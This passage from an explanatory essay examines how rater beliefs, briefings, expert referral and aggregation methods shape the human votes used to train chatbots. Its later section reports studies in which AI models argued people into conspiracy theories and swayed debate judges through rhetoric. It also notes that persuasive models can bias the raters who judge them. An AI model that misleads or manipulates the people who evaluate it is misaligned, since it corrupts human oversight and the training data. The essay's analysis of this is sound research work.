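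In computer simulations, raters with accurate beliefs about the system usually produced the best results. But when the system made small errors, raters who wrongly assumed it made none trained it better than raters who knew about them.

The researchers then tested whether beliefs change real votes. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash chose the more cautious drive more often than those who had seen the safe drive.

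The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the original 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. It therefore shows that a single video can shift votes, but not that ordinary raters hold mistaken beliefs. Nobody in the study rated a chatbot, but a similar effect on chatbot ratings is plausible, since someone who thinks a chatbot consults a medical database may accept an unsupported assurance that they would otherwise question.

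### Asking raters where they stand

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters to examine themselves but gave them no new facts. Thirty crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts. For each text, they named the parts of their background that seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and explained how the two were connected. The researchers call this reflexive annotating.

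Participants took more time, considered how other people might read the text, and sometimes admitted the limits of their understanding or changed their view. Some found it emotionally demanding. The whole task took 32 minutes on average and, at £9 an hour, cost nearly £5 per person.

The study had no comparison group, and fairness has no correct label, so it can't establish that the new verdicts were better. It is most useful for questions of value, where a developer can learn why people disagree. Thinking about their own background doesn't give raters medical knowledge, but a rater who realises how little they know may be more willing to leave a medical question to someone else.

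### What an informed public would choose

Political scientists have two ways of estimating what a population would think if it knew more. One is an experiment, James Fishkin's deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who hold competing views. The participants then retake the original survey, and the organisers treat the new results as an estimate of what the public would think under good conditions.

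Meta used this method with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023, when about 1,500 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants gave their views on general principles rather than voting on pairs of answers. The method suits such questions because participants can spend a few days settling a rule that applies to millions of replies, but it would be far too expensive to use for individual votes.

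Scott Althaus's method is statistical and needs no meeting. He used American election surveys that included a quiz on political facts, and estimated how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds. In simplified form:

P(choosing B) = f(a + b × K + c × X + d × K × X)

K is a person's quiz score, X stands for background characteristics such as age and income, and f turns the total into a probability. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. After fitting the formula, the researcher sets everyone's K to the top score, leaves X unchanged and averages the predictions.

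Suppose half the raters take regular medication, and every rater completes a short quiz on drug safety before choosing between the ibuprofen answers.

| Group | Share with high scores | High scorers choosing B | Low scorers choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes regular medication | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Doesn't | 10% | 70% | 30% |

In the actual vote, B gets 48% and loses. Among high scorers it gets 85%, but three-quarters of them take regular medication, so they don't represent all raters. Averaging the rate for high scorers who take regular medication with the rate for those who don't gives an estimate of 80%.

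The estimate holds only if knowledge causes the difference between high and low scorers' votes. High scorers may instead be more cautious people, who read about drugs and prefer cautious answers. If so, teaching everyone else the facts would change fewer votes than the formula predicts. A developer could check by briefing a random sample of low scorers and seeing whether they change their votes.

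It is unclear whether anyone has applied Althaus's method to votes on AI answers. It can't be applied to Chatbot Arena's data, PRISM or Anthropic's 2022 dataset, because none of them includes a test of what raters know about the subjects they judge. Adding a few quiz questions would take little effort, but a general quiz would be a poor measure of what raters know about a specific subject, such as a particular drug.

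### Passing, splitting and referring

Some design changes would improve the data without teaching raters anything. The simplest is a "cannot tell" button. Chatbot Arena offers "tie" and "both are bad", but both are judgements about the answers, so a visitor who can't tell which answer is safer has no way to say so.

A "cannot tell" button works only if people know when to press it. After the debates run by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But without feedback, the people in the Czech experiment were least accurate when most certain, so the button would have removed their better answers and kept the worst. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick and colleagues also argued in 2002 that "no opinion" options often give people an excuse not to think. To discourage this, a developer could require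 a minimum reading time before the button appears.

If raters judged accuracy and liking separately, as Coyne advises, they could choose "cannot tell" for accuracy and still say which answer they liked. But Wu and Aji's crowdworkers showed that asking about accuracy separately doesn't by itself make raters check it.

Developers can send the questions that lay raters can't answer to experts, but first they have to find them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between AI models as the signal. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and the researchers scored each remark by how divided the models were:

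disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

Here *p* is the share of models choosing a given label and *n* is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if every model gives a different label.

Experts then labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and a language model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Models following the new instructions matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models following instructions that experts had refined over six months.

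The study concerned labels for teaching strategies, and its results may not hold for preference votes. The approach misses errors that every model makes, because these get a disagreement score of 0 and experts never see them. A developer should also send experts a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

### Who chooses the information

Informing raters gives influence to whoever writes the briefing, critique or quiz. A developer that wants votes for answer A can show raters a true but selective paragraph about how many people take ibuprofen without harm. Even an honest developer has a problem if its own model writes the explanations, because raters will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and the developer will then train on those mistakes as human judgement.

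The experiments give this objection a good deal of support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for it or against it. The models could move belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative than those that argued against it. Judges can still be misled when the AI has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report that rhetorical techniques moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

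But the experiment by Costello and colleagues also had more encouraging results. Arguments against the theories produced more large changes in belief than arguments for them, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The researchers had also told the models that they could lie, which developers don't have to do.

Leaving raters uninformed isn't neutral either, because the two answers are also meant to inform them, and a model that has learned to sound convincing already influences their votes. An added source helps if it makes the result depend more on the facts and less on who presents them.

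A passage from a named source is harder to abuse than an explanation with no source, because raters and outsiders can check it more easily. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters what a system can do through a representative sample of its behaviour, without hiding its failures. Fishkin's organisers balance their briefing materials, which works well for disputes about values. On a settled question of fact, giving both sides equal space can make a false answer seem reasonable, as ChatGPT's two-sided explanations did.

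A developer can also measure how much its help sways raters. It could include some explanations it knows are wrong, count how many raters follow them, and correct the errors afterwards. Si and colleagues measured this effect using explanations that ChatGPT had got wrong by accident. Raters who saw these explanations followed them 65% of the time, while people who saw only the claims got the same items wrong 51% of the time.
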